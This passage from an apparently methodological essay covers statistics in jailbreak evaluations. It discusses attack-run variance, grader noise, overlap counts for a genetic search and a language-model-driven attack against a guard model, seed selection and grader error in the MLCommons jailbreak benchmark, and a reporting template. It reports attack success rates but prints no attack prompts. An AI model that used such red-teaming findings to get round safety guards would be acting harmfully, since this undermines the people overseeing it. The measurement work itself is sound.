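The intervals for these 15 pairs are typically about 0.35 wide, which corresponds to a standard error of about 0.089. The standard deviation between runs of the same pair was about 0.083. Variation between runs of the attack therefore seems to account for most of the uncertainty in these correlations, and the choice of behaviours for little of it. This estimate is rough because there are only three runs and the pairs share safeguards. Each run's interval already includes the variation between runs, so adding it again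 would count it twice.

Three runs were also barely enough for the main comparison. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested whether two safeguards fail together more often than two runs of the attack agree without safeguards. On Llama 2, the first two runs gave a baseline correlation of 0.504, and none of the 21 pairs of safeguards exceeded it. Adding the third run lowered the average baseline correlation to 0.304, which eight pairs exceeded.

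#### Regrading compared with rerunning

The same study directly measured grader noise on jailbreak responses. In 6,474 pairs of calls with identical text at temperature zero, the grader's two success-or-failure verdicts differed 4.7% of the time. This is close to the 4.5% flip rate assumed in the invented study of 50 behaviours.

Alotaibi and Ahmed then split repeated verdicts on the same responses into two sets and took the majority verdict in each. These majority verdicts had an average correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.62 between runs of the attack. An interval from regrading alone would therefore miss most of the variation from rerunning the attack on the same behaviours.

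#### Two attacks with published overlap

The study also reports the counts that were missing for ICA and GCG. It compares a genetic search with an attack driven by a language model on the same 100 behaviours, with three runs of each.

| Defence on Vicuna | Both succeed | Only genetic search | Only language-model attack | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 161 | 6 | 72 |
| Guard model | 3 | 6 | 55 | 236 |

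With no defence, the genetic search leads by 52 points. The interval's half-width is 6 points if all 300 paired results are independent and 11 if the three results on each behaviour are always the same. With the guard model in place, the language-model attack leads by 16 points, with a half-width between 5 and 8. The correlation between runs is unknown, but each lead exceeds even its largest half-width, so the leading attack differs between the two conditions.

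The genetic search tried a median of 720 candidate prompts per behaviour, and the other attack tried a median of 24. The intervals therefore support claims about these two configurations against each defence, but they don't show which kind of attack would do better with an equal budget.

The success rates in this study also come with a range that looks like a confidence interval but covers only missing verdicts. The grader declined to judge 28 of the undefended model's responses. Counting all of them as failures gives a success rate of 0.66, and counting all of them as successes gives 0.75. The range does not show how much the rate would vary with a different set of behaviours.

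### Screened and reused seeds

In the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for the unaltered seed prompts to 18.65% under attack. Both figures are averages over eight open-weight systems, and the second is also averaged over eleven attacks. MLCommons published no margins of error for either figure. It withheld results for individual systems in each hazard category because it had decided that such sensitive figures need margins of error, and it could calculate only margins that reflected sampling variation, not grader error.

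Sampling variation alone is unlikely to explain the overall rise. The baseline has 264 × 8 = 2,112 responses, and there could be eleven times as many under attack, but all of them come from 264 seeds. The most cautious approach is to give each seed the weight of a single pass-or-fail result, however many responses it produced. This gives an interval of 7.6 ± 6.0 points, which still excludes zero. The interval would be wider only if seeds that were riskier without an attack tended to be safer under one.

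That interval treats the seeds as a random sample, but MLCommons selected them in several steps. It ran about 12,000 prompts from its AILuminate practice set through 12 systems and kept those for which the grader judged at least two responses unsafe. It then ranked these by the number of safe responses and took the top 75 in each hazard category. From each 75, two reviewers chose 24 that were short, clear and easy to transform.

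The seeds therefore represent requests that most systems handle safely but a few do not. A seed with exactly two unsafe responses in the screening had an unsafe rate of 17% there, however rare unsafe responses were among the other prompts in its category. The baseline of 11.08% thus depends partly on the selection rule. A different rule could have given a different baseline and left the attacks more or less room to raise it.

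#### Claims about hazards, systems and attacks

Each hazard category's baseline uses 24 seeds and 192 responses. The 1.56% rate for violent crimes comes from three unsafe responses. For sexual content, 39 responses were unsafe (20.31%), and the rate under attack was 2.64 points lower. The confidence interval for this baseline alone has a half-width of about 6 points if all 192 responses are independent, and 16 points if the eight systems always agree on a seed. Pairing results by seed would cancel some of this uncertainty, but without seed-level results, the small decrease could easily be due to chance.

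A claim about AI systems in general would need an interval based on variation between systems. The three smaller systems had an average rise of about 21 points, which implies an average near zero for the five larger ones. With the eight systems as the sampling unit, that difference alone makes the interval at least as wide as 7.6 ± 9.3 points. The data thus support a rise on these eight systems, but another eight might not show one on average. MLCommons chose the systems mainly by download counts, so they aren't a random sample. One of them had also helped generate an attack and select attack settings, which may have exaggerated its rise.

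The comparison between types of attack has the same limit. Role-play and template attacks averaged an unsafe rate of 35.7%, and wrapper and schema attacks averaged 32.8%. Eleven attacks represent seven categories, so most categories have only one or two. More seeds would make the estimates for those attacks more precise, but would not measure how much results vary across other attacks in the same category.

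#### Error rates that cannot apply

The grader is a bigger problem than the number of seeds. On the human-labelled responses, it judged 37.9% of safe responses to be unsafe and missed 16.4% of unsafe ones. With those error rates, it should label at least 37.9% of responses unsafe even if every system were perfectly safe. The published rates of 11.08% and 18.65% are far below that. Correcting the 18.65% rate with the Rogan–Gladen formula gives (0.1865 − 0.379) / (0.836 − 0.379), an impossible rate of about −42%.

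The grader must therefore have made fewer false positives on the benchmark's responses than on the labelled ones, probably because the benchmark contains more plain refusals, which are easy to grade. This means nobody can use the published error rates to correct the headline result.

Different grader error rates in the two conditions could account for the whole rise. Suppose 10% of responses are truly unsafe both with and without an attack, and the grader catches 83.6% of them. If it also labels 3% of safe responses unsafe at baseline and 11.4% under attack, the measured rates are about 11% and 19%. This scenario is invented, but MLCommons itself notes that attacked prompts produce responses that are harder to grade and that grader errors may not cancel between conditions.

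The 859 labelled responses come from only 15 seeds. With a correlation of 0.1 between responses to the same seed, the design effect is about 6.6, so the set carries about as much information as 130 independent responses. It contains no examples of two attacks added later. Nine people labelled an initial 40 responses and agreed well on the final verdict, with a reliability of 0.88, but one person labelled the rest.

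MLCommons describes this release as a design study, a first run to measure how much each part of the process adds to the variance. In it, human labels varied more with the system that wrote the response than with the person labelling it, so MLCommons plans to draw labelled responses from more systems. It also plans to improve the grader and sample seeds more systematically.

### A reporting sentence and table

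The invented study of 50 behaviours and five grading passes can serve as a model. Its main result fits into a short paragraph:

> On 50 behaviours from [test set], attack A's success rate was 8 percentage points higher than attack B's (95% interval −3 to 19, from variation between behaviours). We collected one response per attacked behaviour and averaged the scores from five grading passes by [grader and version]. Variation between grading passes alone gives an interval of 5 to 11 points. Neither interval accounts for errors the grader makes consistently.

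A table can supply the rest. The entries below describe the same invented study.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Claim | A beats B on other behaviours of this kind, for this target model and grader |
| Behaviours | 50 distinct requests, with their source, the selection rule and any near-copies |
| Attack runs | One per behaviour, with the settings and budget of each attack |
| Responses | One per attacked behaviour, with no selection by a grader |
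| Grader | Name, version, instructions, temperature and success threshold |
| Grading | Five passes, with both attacks' responses shuffled together |
| First-pass results | Both succeed 13, only A 7, only B 3, neither 27 |
| Unaltered requests | Success rate with the same number of responses |
| Behaviour interval | 8 points, −3 to 19 |
| Grader-only interval | 8 points, 5 to 11 |
| Human check | None, so the grader's error rates on A and B are unknown |
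| Not tested | Other target models, graders and attack budgets |

A study with human labels would replace the "none" with the true and false positive rates for each attack and the number of labelled responses used to estimate each rate. A study with several attack runs would state the number of runs separately from the number of behaviours, so that readers don't confuse the two. The checklist that Monteuuis and colleagues propose covers the grader's temperature and how many verdicts must agree, but it should also include the number of distinct behaviours.

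The most useful addition is a data file with one row for every grade. Each row needs the verdict and codes for the behaviour, its cluster if it has one, the attack, the run, the response and the grading pass. The file doesn't need the text of the prompts or responses, so a group that keeps its test set secret could publish it with anonymous codes. Alotaibi and Ahmed published the per-behaviour results behind all their estimates.
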